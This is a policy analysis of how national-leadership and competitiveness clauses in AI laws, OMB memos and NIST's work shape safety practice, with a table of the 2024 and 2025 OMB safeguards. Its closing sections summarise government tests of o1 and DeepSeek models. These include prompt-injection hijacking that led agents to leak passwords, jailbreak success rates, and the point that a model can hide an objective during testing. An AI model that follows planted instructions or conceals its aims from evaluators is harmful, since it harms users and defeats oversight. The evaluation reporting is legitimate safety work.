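# How competitiveness clauses in AI legislation shape what safety agencies put into practice

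## Competitiveness clauses and where a law can place safety

A competitiveness clause is a passage in a law, executive order or national strategy that makes national leadership, economic growth or innovation an aim or a limit alongside safety. Such clauses appear in government documents on artificial intelligence (AI) almost everywhere. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national strategies and found that 59 aimed to make the country a leader in AI and 68 endorsed the ethical use of AI, so at least 53 did both.

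When a law aims at both safety and competitiveness, the implementing agency, the public body that turns the law into guidance, tests, rules or enforcement, has to act on both. South Korea's framework act on AI, which took effect in January 2026, shows the difficulty. *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists protecting citizens' rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness among the act's aims. In the translation from the research centre CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the act's list of "high-impact" AI areas ends with an open item covering other areas that significantly affect life, physical safety and basic rights, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". The officials who write that decree can define the category broadly,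 which protects more people at more cost to companies, or narrowly, and the act's stated aims support either choice.

Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, notes that legislators who delegate cannot know for certain how the implementing body will read the statute, which some scholars call a policy "lottery". The question here is whether a competitiveness clause makes that body more likely to favor one kind of safety over another, and which kind.

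### Four forms of the clause

The mildest form of competitiveness clause is a statement of purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, restates the Act's aims, including "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights" and "supporting innovation". A purpose clause imposes no duties, but when a later provision is unclear, officials and judges look for the reading that fits the aims, and these two aims can support different readings.

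A legislature can go further and make growth a factor that the agency must weigh. Under section 108 of the UK's *Deregulation Act 2015*, certain regulators must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth", and must consider in particular whether their action is necessary and proportionate. According to the Act's explanatory notes, a review had found that regulators tended to treat growth as subsidiary to their statutory duties. But the UK government told regulators in its *Growth Duty Statutory Guidance* (2024) that the duty "does not legitimise non-compliance with other duties or objectives". A regulator complies with the growth duty if it considers growth, explains why a rule is still necessary and then issues the rule.

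A limit takes an option away from officials. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, has one in its section on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot base a licence on that section, but this is narrower than an outright ban because the order leaves agencies' existing statutory powers in place.

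Competitiveness can also be part of the agency's own mission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes its mission as "To promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" through measurement science, standards and technology (NIST, 2009). If a government gives such an agency a safety task, the agency has a dual mandate to promote an industry and to protect people from it. The document that assigns the task may not mention competitiveness, so someone who reads only that document could miss half of the mandate.

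### From text to practice

Putting safety into practice means turning the word into specific things that someone must do, measure or report. Definitions usually come first because they determine who falls under a rule. For example, the EU's 2026 amendment narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI whose only function is something like user assistance or convenience. Such a system no longer qualifies as high-risk on the ground that it is a safety component, so the stricter rules for high-risk uses can stop applying to it even if the rules themselves stay the same.

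Companies use guidance to work out what would satisfy a legal duty, and much of that guidance is written outside the legislature. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to make its broad requirements concrete, and industry does much to shape both. Someone must also choose what a test measures. The White House order directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous for some unrelated reason would not cross its threshold.

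How much of this work gets done depends on budget and staff, which the texts tend to leave unspecified. The American order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". The EU amendment calls for a "sufficient number of permanent personnel" at the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for supervising AI, but leaves funding to the budget procedure.

Deadlines also slip. The Commission missed a statutory date for guidance on classification, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) attributes to both unresolved questions of interpretation and administrative sequencing. The last step is enforcement, and the same paper found that authorities had announced none under the AI Act as of early 2026, although the Act's bans on certain practices had been enforceable since August 2025. Safety protections can weaken at any of these steps without a change to the law's wording.

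### Five places to put safety

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses engineers' usual definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which comes from an international standard. The definition leaves open who must reduce the risk. An AI law can put that work in five places.

A law can place safety in the user's competence by having an agency train people to use AI properly and notice its errors. This goal is usually called AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and judge AI systems, though laws define it differently. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four public frameworks, including one from the US Department of Labor. They found that all four picture the learner as a careful and responsible user of AI outputs and say little about how the public might take part in governing the systems. Their objection is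 political, but training also has a practical limit. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026), which concerns AI agents that take actions on a person's behalf, accepts that education alone cannot resolve the risks. If a product asks for permission only as a single block, even a well-trained user cannot allow some actions and refuse others.

A law can also place safety in the procedures of the deployer, an organisation such as a hospital or bank that uses an AI system in its own work. These procedures might include human review of decisions or a log of incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Where duties apply there, they mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. This is partly because four in five of the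 bodies responsible have mandates older than general-purpose AI and were already regulating those organisations for other purposes.

An agency can instead judge safety by how the model behaves in tests, where evaluators give it tasks and record what it does. According to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), these tests work well for showing that a capability is present or for putting bounds on bias. They cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test leaves the same record as a model without one. Test results also change nothing unless someone acts on them, and almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues mapped lacks the power to do so.

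That power usually depends on developer duties, which are legal obligations on the company that builds the model, such as testing it, publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. These duties cover the stage where training determines a model's capabilities, but they are rare. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

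Finally, safety can mean the state protecting the country's networks, secrets and AI models from hostile governments and criminals. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) treats this as more than a new name, because the government put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of the institute's mission.

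A single law can use all five places. Safety "narrows" when duties, money and staff shift from most of them to one or two.

### One sentence, three agencies

Suppose three countries pass the same law, whose only instruction is for an agency to "promote safe use of AI and national leadership in AI". In each country, hospitals have begun to use a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose of a drug. One country assigns the task to its skills agency, another to its measurement laboratory and the third to its medicines regulator.

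| Step | Skills agency: a training course | Laboratory: a test suite | Medicines regulator: a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "safe use" | Nurses catch the wrong dose | The model's error rate is known | No hospital can buy a model with too high an error rate |
| Guidance | A syllabus for hospitals | A published test method | Application rules for developers |
| Test | An exam for nurses | Dosing questions for the model | The developer's evidence, which the regulator checks |
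| Budget and staff | Teachers | Engineers and computing time | Engineers, lawyers and inspectors |
| Deadline | 100,000 nurses trained in two years | First results within a year | Approval before sale |
| Enforcement | None | Publication of the results | Refusal, fines or withdrawal |
| Argument for leadership | Skilled staff adopt AI sooner | Good measurements help sellers prove quality | Foreign buyers trust licensed models |

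All three agencies have complied in good faith, and each can explain how it meets the half of the sentence about leadership, but how well the patient is protected differs a good deal. The course protects her only if a nurse is paying attention at the end of a shift. The test suite helps her if the hospital reads the results. The licence keeps the worst models out of the hospital, perhaps along with some useful ones whose developers were deterred by the paperwork.

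The word "use" slightly favours the skills agency, though the medicines regulator could reply that a drug is safe to use only if the drug itself is safe. The form of the competitiveness clause probably matters more. A statement of purpose leaves all three options open. If competitiveness is a factor to weigh, the medicines regulator has to write an extra justification, but the skills agency is hardly affected because it regulates nobody. A limit that ruled out licensing would remove one column of the table. A legislature also influences the choice by picking an agency with a competitiveness mission, even before anyone interprets the law's wording. A measurement laboratory, for example, will tend to approach safety through measurement.

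### The claim and what would count against it

One claim is that competitiveness clauses reduce safety to users' competence, so that an agency under pressure to serve both safety and competitiveness ends up teaching people to use AI well. A training course speeds up adoption and requires nothing of developers, while a licence delays a release. If the claim is right, then after a government adds or strengthens a competitiveness clause, measures aimed at users will survive or grow, and requirements for models and developers will shrink or never appear.

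It would count against the claim if developer duties survived or tightened under strong competitiveness wording, or if user measures shrank too. There is already one example of user measures shrinking. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The 2026 amendment, which cites the burden on smaller companies, only requires them to take measures to support AI literacy. If training were the low-burden option that the claim describes, legislators would have had less reason to weaken this requirement.

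On a rival account, safety still narrows, but towards something else, such as national defence or simpler testing. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" in which competition between states, the rush to deploy and ease of measurement all favour tests of outward behaviour over deeper inspection of the model. They present this as a reasonable expectation and do not claim to have proved the cause.

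Alternatively, the wording may matter little. The web page *Symbolic implementation* summarises political scientist Richard Matland's 1995 model, in which the strength of local coalitions shapes the outcome when a policy is both vague and contested. On that view, an agency's budget, its existing powers and the groups that lobby it would explain its choices, with or without a competitiveness clause. Agencies that act differently under similar clauses, or alike under different ones, would be evidence for this view.

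Duties that "never appear" are weak evidence for the prediction. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and the governments involved can neither license nor tax the developers they face. Developer duties are normally missing there, and a competitiveness clause may have nothing to do with it. A duty that was in a draft or an earlier law and then disappeared is much more informative.

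For the same reason, a before-and-after comparison of texts is better evidence than a word count. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found economic competitiveness in 95 percent of the national strategies it covered, and a feature that almost every text shares cannot explain why agencies differ. Practice does differ, since fewer than 30 of the 74 strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's sample focus on legislation and regulation.

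Counts also don't show what a passage does. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, that scores AI policies by how closely their language matches themes such as safety or industrial policy. They warn that the scores measure whether a topic is present and cannot distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it. A law that requires licences and a law that forbids them could therefore get similar scores.

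Translation is also a problem, because the Chinese root *anquan* covers both safety and security. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted 112 mentions of national strategic development in Chinese AI governance texts and 86 of "security and controllability". The three sub-headings under security add up to 106, presumably because some mentions fell under more than one. Someone has to read each mention to tell whether it concerns a patient's safety or the security of the state.

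Comparing two versions of one text avoids most of this, because the country, the subject and usually the authors stay the same. For example, Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described the signed Executive Order 14409 as nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. But the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), noted that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while the signed order allowed up to 30. That change cut the government's maximum time by two-thirds, but it would barely affect a word count.

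One weakness of the method is that a new clause often arrives with a new government or a more capable generation of models, and either could be the real cause of what the agency does next. The order of events helps. If an agency dropped a test before the clause existed, the clause did not cause that decision.

The comparison must also cover what agencies did, and their own accounts are a poor guide to that. In *Regulating for growth* (2026), a report from the NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog, 71 percent of the regulators surveyed said they were implementing the duty to consider growth. But according to the NAO's *DBT and HMT must improve support for regulators to kickstart economic growth*, the business department had never monitored the duty, so it could not assess whether the duty had made any difference.

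## How the White House told US agencies to regulate and use AI

US presidents direct federal agencies partly through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' spending and draft regulations. OMB has twice had to turn the goal of American leadership in AI into instructions for agencies. In 2020 it told them how to approach regulating companies' AI. In 2024 it told them how to manage risks from the AI they use themselves, and in 2025, under a new president, it rewrote those rules although the statute behind them hadn't changed.

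### Leadership as a reason to hold back

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "scientific, technological, and economic leadership" in AI. Its five principles included training workers to develop and apply AI, and protecting civil liberties and privacy. Under the principle on technical standards, the government is to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies", but the order does not explain what makes testing or deployment safe. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 180 days to write guidance for regulators, and OMB took 21 months.

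OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), or M-21-06, covers AI outside the federal government. OMB wrote that agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high ...". A precautionary approach restricts a product until there is good evidence that it is safe. OMB objected that such an approach could deprive society of AI's benefits and undermine American leadership.

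The sentence does little to limit agencies, because no agency would describe its own standard as impossibly high. Agencies also had to follow their statutes, including any that require precaution.

OMB's method for judging risk probably had more practical effect. OMB told agencies to compare an AI application with whatever it would replace, and added that regulations should "presumably" permit an application that lowers the overall risk. Suppose that radiologists miss six tumours in a hundred and an AI system misses four. Under OMB's test, regulators should probably allow the system. A more precautionary regulator might first ask whether the developer could reduce the misses to two, or whether the four missed tumours are mostly in one group of patients.

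OMB also asked agencies to assess a rule's effect on innovation and growth, and to consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. If it was not, they could issue guidance, run pilot programmes with exemptions from existing rules, or rely on voluntary standards. OMB suggested consumer education as an option for lower-risk applications. The memo's safety principle emphasises security. OMB asked agencies to promote systems that are safe and work as intended, then told them to pay particular attention to protecting the information in those systems, and also discussed cyberattacks, malicious use and national security.

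The memo also contains passages that an agency could have quoted to defend a decision to regulate. OMB accepted that a regulation which reduces accidents can build public trust and so help the industry grow, and it called targeted schemes for checking products against health and safety requirements "essential" to flexible regulation.

### The missing agency plans

By 17 May 2021, agencies with regulatory powers had to send OMB a plan for following the memo and post it online. OMB asked which statutes let them regulate AI, what information they collected from companies, which regulatory barriers stakeholders had identified, and what new rules they were considering. It did not ask about harms that existing rules fail to cover, so an agency could complete the plan without describing any danger to the public.

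Few agencies submitted the required plans. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether the government had carried out the 2019 leadership order, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split the texts into 45 requirements and searched public documents in October and November 2022 for evidence that each had been met. They could verify fewer than 40 percent. They also examined 41 agencies that were probably required to submit a plan and found that about 88 percent, all but roughly five, had not done so.

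The Department of Energy's public response to the memo, *M-21-06* (2021), is a web page stating that the department "has no information in response." The page gives no reason. The department oversees the national laboratories and sets efficiency standards for appliances, so it may have had few rules on AI to report.

The Stanford team relied on public material, so it may have missed plans that agencies sent to OMB but never posted, though those agencies would still have broken the instruction to publish. Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague mandates that left agencies unsure whether they had to comply. The change of government probably contributed too, because the plans came due four months after Trump left office, when the officials who had asked for them were gone.

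These findings fit the view that an agency's capacity matters more than the wording of its instructions. The same study found that nearly half of the agencies it checked had failed to publish the inventory of AI uses required by the order on trustworthy AI. Agencies neglected paperwork about both trust and leadership, though they neglected the leadership paperwork more.

M-21-06 may have had an effect despite the missing plans. An agency that followed its advice to hold back from regulating would have nothing to publish, so it would look the same as an agency that ignored the memo. OMB also reviews significant draft regulations before agencies issue them, and it could apply the memo then, whether or not an agency had filed a plan. A footnote in OMB's 2025 instructions on government AI still refers agencies to M-21-06 for guidance on regulating AI outside the government.

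### One statute and two sets of rules

The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, covers the government's own AI. One of its purposes is to encourage federal AI programmes that make the United States more competitive. Another is to adopt technology in line with American values. LegiList's summary of the bill, *Advancing American AI Act*, gives "the protection of privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties" as examples of these values. The act does not rank its purposes, so OMB had considerable freedom to decide what agencies should do about them.

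OMB used that freedom in two memos. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, told agencies to pursue innovation while managing risks, "particularly those affecting the rights and safety of the public". Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, begins with the aim of advancing "the United States' global AI dominance" and promoting responsible innovation. The memos carried out Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 and Donald Trump's Executive Order 14179, respectively. When M-25-21 came out, the White House (2025) quoted the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, who blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

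The 2025 memo kept the main structure of the 2024 memo's safeguards. The 2024 memo had two overlapping categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with extra protections for the latter. The 2025 memo merges them into "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must apply minimum practices to such AI or stop using it.

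| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test performance in realistic conditions | Test against expected real-world outcomes | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data, risks; separate independent evaluation | Same topics, plus costs, internal independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Kept and expanded |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible | Loosened |
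| Operator training | Periodic and specific to the system; covers over-reliance on AI | Periodic and specific to the system | Kept, slightly shortened |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that AI may not take alone | Oversight "suitable" for the use | Loosened |
| Notice | Plain-language public information; tell people about adverse AI-enabled decisions | No separate requirement to tell the person | Mostly cut |
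| Appeal | Human review and remedy for rights-impacting AI | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" for all high-impact AI | Reworded, wider scope |
| Opt-out | Human alternative for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Cut for ordinary use |
| Bias checks | Test for and reduce unfair disparities, before and during use | Cover unlawful discrimination in the assessment and monitoring | Narrowed |
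| Waivers | Chief AI officer may grant them, with reasons | Same | Kept |

A benefits office might use AI to flag possible fraud and stop a claimant's payments because of a false alarm. Under both memos, the office should have tested the system, assessed its effects and trained the staff who read its output, and the claimant can ask a person to review her case. But under the 2024 memo, the office should also have told her that AI contributed to the decision. Without that notice, she may appeal by arguing that her documents were in order, without thinking to question the system. The office may then correct her case but leave the fault that caused the error.

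Merging the two categories removed some protections but extended another. Appeals were once required only for rights-impacting AI, and the requirement now also covers, at least on paper, AI that affects physical safety. This may add little in practice, because an appeal helps someone who has lost a benefit more than someone injured by a machine.

OMB also made the practices easier to avoid or postpone. The 2025 memo exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. The 2024 memo had required agencies to comply or stop using the AI by 1 December 2024, as the law firm Crowell notes in *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. The 2025 memo gave agencies 365 days to document that they had put its practices in place, which moved the deadline to April 2026.

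If caseworkers treat the fraud score as one consideration among several, the office may conclude that the score is not a "principal basis" for their decisions. The system would then not count as high-impact, and none of the minimum practices would apply. OMB lists purposes it presumes to be high-impact, including fraud detection in government services. For uses on that list, an official must explain in writing why a system is not high-impact, and the agency must publish a summary. The 2025 list no longer names election infrastructure and student admissions, as the 2024 list did, although the 2025 general definition of high-impact AI still covers critical infrastructure and access to education.

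Commentators have mostly stressed how much OMB kept. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that OMB retained chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories and the core risk practices. The Federation of American Scientists considers the newer memo similar but more flexible, leaving more to each agency. Friedler (2026) treats both memos as significant civil rights protections. The emphasis on continuity is fair for the overall structure, but less so for notice and opt-out, which gave affected people something they could use without relying on the agency's judgement.

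### What agencies did with the rules

Agencies responded to the 2024 memo far better than they had to M-21-06. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that by October 2024, 86 percent of large agencies had published either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use the AI in question. For the M-21-06 plans, the comparable figure was 12 percent. Both memos promoted innovation, so competitiveness wording cannot explain the gap. By 2024, agencies had a named official in charge of AI, and the administration that had requested the plans was still in office when they came due.

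Agencies' next round of plans changed only slightly after the 2025 switch to "dominance", according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. Some agencies reported progress on risk management, while the Justice and Defense Departments had yet to post their plans. FedScoop also found that agencies described mostly the same barriers to adoption as before, despite OMB's promise to cut bureaucracy. Some of this continuity may be due to OMB's templates for the plans, which let officials reuse the previous year's answers. The plans are also limited evidence of practice because they describe what agencies intend to do.

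Inventories are closer to practice because agencies must list the systems they use or are developing. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies list high-impact uses one by one, but they can report certain widely used commercial tools in consolidated form. An office chatbot can therefore take up less of the inventory than a system that screens asylum claims.

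The number of reported AI uses rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 at 41 agencies, according to a summary of a Brookings study by the Digital Government Hub (2026). The 2025 memo can't account for the whole increase, since the period began under Biden and coincided with the spread of generative AI. Better reporting could also explain part of it. The Brookings study, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, describes adoption as a bipartisan priority and finds that its scale and pace vary significantly by agency.

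None of this shows how often agencies skipped a test or an assessment. Finding that out would require looking at waivers, on which there is much less public evidence. A chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of its waivers or state that it has none. The same officer is also supposed to "champion their agency's AI goals". An official who has spent a year persuading colleagues to adopt a system may find it hard to decide that its test results are too poor to use it.

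Independent audits would be a better check than the officers' own reasons. But the deadline for documenting the practices only passed in April 2026, so auditors have had little time to examine how agencies met it.

### Operator training and the person affected

The two memos offer a fairly clean test of whether competitiveness wording shifts safety towards user competence. Training was one of nine practices for all covered AI in 2024, with six more for rights-impacting systems, and one of seven in 2025. Its share grew mostly because OMB merged or cut other practices. OMB added nothing to the training requirement and dropped the reference to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. That would be a strange cut if OMB wanted trained staff to make up for weaker safeguards elsewhere, because their main task would be to notice the machine's errors.

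In the 2025 memo's section on the federal workforce, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, OMB gave a different reason for training staff about AI, writing that it "improves efficiency and increases AI adoption". Large agencies also had to include plans for AI literacy in their new AI strategies. This gives some support to the idea that governments like training because it speeds up adoption. But training did not replace the agencies' duties to test high-impact systems and assess their effects.

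The clearest losses were in notice, opt-out and bias checks, which protect the people affected by a decision. Safety requirements therefore shifted towards the agency's internal procedures and away from protecting claimants. It is less clear that competitiveness was the reason. If OMB had mainly wanted faster deployment, the obvious requirements to cut were testing and impact assessment, because they delay a launch, whereas telling a claimant afterwards that AI was involved does not. The Trump administration was also ending equity programmes across the government at the time, which more directly explains the weaker bias checks.

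OMB may have kept testing because it helps agencies as buyers. A system that fails wastes money, and OMB's new impact assessment covers costs and expected savings. Both memos regulate agencies as deployers of AI, so they offer less evidence about developers' duties. The 2025 memo affects the companies that build AI mainly through purchasing, where OMB recommends that agencies test products in real-world conditions and consider contract terms on monitoring and improvement. A vendor can refuse such terms without breaking a rule, though it may lose the sale.

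## The US standards agency and its AI testing center

OMB's memos to agencies cover the AI that agencies use and the rules they write. The government has relied on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Department of Commerce, to test AI models and advise everyone else. NIST cannot license AI models, fine their developers or take models off the market. Its mission already included competitiveness, one half of its dual mandate, before it did any work on AI safety.

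### Leadership and trust in one statute

The other half came from Congress. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, created a programme to coordinate federal AI research. The programme's first purpose is continued US leadership in AI research and development, and its second is to "lead the world in the development and use of trustworthy" AI systems. Congress treated trustworthiness as another area to lead in and gave no instruction for cases where making a system trustworthy would slow it down.

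Congress gave NIST more precise instructions. It ordered a "voluntary risk management framework" within two years and required NIST to define properties including safety, security, privacy, fairness and bias. The word "voluntary" limited NIST more than the references to leadership did, because it meant that no company would have to comply. But the word may have made little difference. NIST had already published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014 and, without regulatory powers, would probably have done the same for AI.

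### The risk framework

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. It defines a safe system as one that, under defined conditions, does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. NIST warns that these characteristics can conflict. For instance, a full explanation of a decision may expose someone's private data.

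The framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital could apply them to a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose of a drug. The hospital governs by deciding who is responsible for the chatbot and who may switch it off. It maps the risk by writing down where nurses will use the chatbot and what harm a wrong dose could cause. It measures the risk by testing how often the chatbot gets the dose wrong in realistic cases. It could then manage the risk by fixing the chatbot, restricting it to less dangerous drugs or dropping it.

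NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Two hospitals could both follow it even if one accepts one wrong dose in a hundred from an AI system and the other accepts one in ten thousand. NIST advises organisations to stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, but each organisation decides what is unacceptable.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not reduce safety to users' competence, although an agency with a mission to promote competitiveness would be a likely place to see that happen. NIST wrote that safe operation depends partly on responsible decisions by deployers and end users, but it also listed responsible design and development, clear information for deployers, and records of risks based on real incidents. Staff training is one of dozens of items in the framework, and most of the others concern what organisations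 do before end users encounter the system.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One clear target was a passage under "govern" that advised organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when staffing AI risk management. The order left the seven characteristics unchanged. Fairness, one of them, would have been awkward to remove because the 2020 act names both fairness and bias among the properties NIST has to define.

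These deletions seem unlikely to make anyone more competitive. Companies were already free to ignore the passages, few of which would have delayed a product. The administration's wider campaign against equity programmes better explains both the order and the weaker bias checks in OMB's 2025 memo. The edits still narrow the framework, because the revised version would do less to prompt companies to ask whether their products spread false information.

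### A safety institute loses the word "safety"

In 2023, few tests existed for measuring the risks of the most capable AI models. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST that November. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it aimed to reduce the risks from models and watermark content so that people could tell synthetic material from real. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations, though no law required them to.

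In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He justified the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The complaint fits the institute poorly, because it had no power to regulate and tested models by agreement with their developers.

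Many of the center's new tasks would also have suited the old institute. The center was to write guidelines on AI security, make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" may matter, since it gives officials a reason to set aside dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate in a test, such as a model that conceals its aims.

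Other tasks had more to do with rivalry between countries. Lutnick told the center to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. He also told the center, which measures how dangerous American models are, to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

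Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as more or less the same. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote of "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

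The center's published tests are better evidence of what it counts as a risk than the later name changes are. The consortium of outside organisations that works with the center began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and NIST renamed it in May 2026. By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That name followed an order to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes. NIST's general web page on AI, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* too.

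### Testing o1 before its release

In December 2024 US AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a joint report on tests they ran before the model's public release. They tested its abilities in hacking, biological research, and software and AI development, all of which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, among others, helped the American side, so national security was central to the tests well before the renaming.

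For the hacking test, US AISI gave o1 forty puzzles from public security competitions. Each puzzle hides a string of text, called a flag, that a player can reach only by exploiting a weakness. The model had command-line tools and up to 100 messages to find the flag, and it tried every puzzle ten times. The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) technical report counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten attempts worked, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. By that measure, o1 solved 45 percent of the puzzles and the best of the older models tested solved 35 percent. Their average success rates for a single attempt were 35 and 30 percent, respectively.

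In biology, o1 did about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice questions, and better when it had software for analysing DNA and protein sequences. In the AI development test, it had to improve another machine-learning model. On a scale where 100 percent is the best improvement humans had achieved, o1 scored 48 percent and the best comparison model scored 49 percent.

The testers had limited time and worked with a version of o1 that lacked some of the final safeguards. They told readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release. They also wrote that their figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" between different companies' models. They included the other models only to help interpret o1's scores.

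### Testing DeepSeek against American models

Nine months later, the center made the comparison between models its main subject. The Action Plan had told it to study Chinese frontier models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives six main findings, and three of them concern the market:

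- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.
- One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.
- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

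The center also tested security, starting with whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent, for example by planting instructions that divert it from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords. The center also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a forbidden request so that the model answers it. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

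The last finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. That multiple sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek's models, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models.

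Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The testers of o1 had warned readers against using their numbers in that way. But the hijacking and jailbreaking results would help buyers anywhere, and users could not easily have discovered either weakness on their own. An employee who has learned to check an agent's answers for mistakes may never see the planted instruction that makes the agent send out a password.

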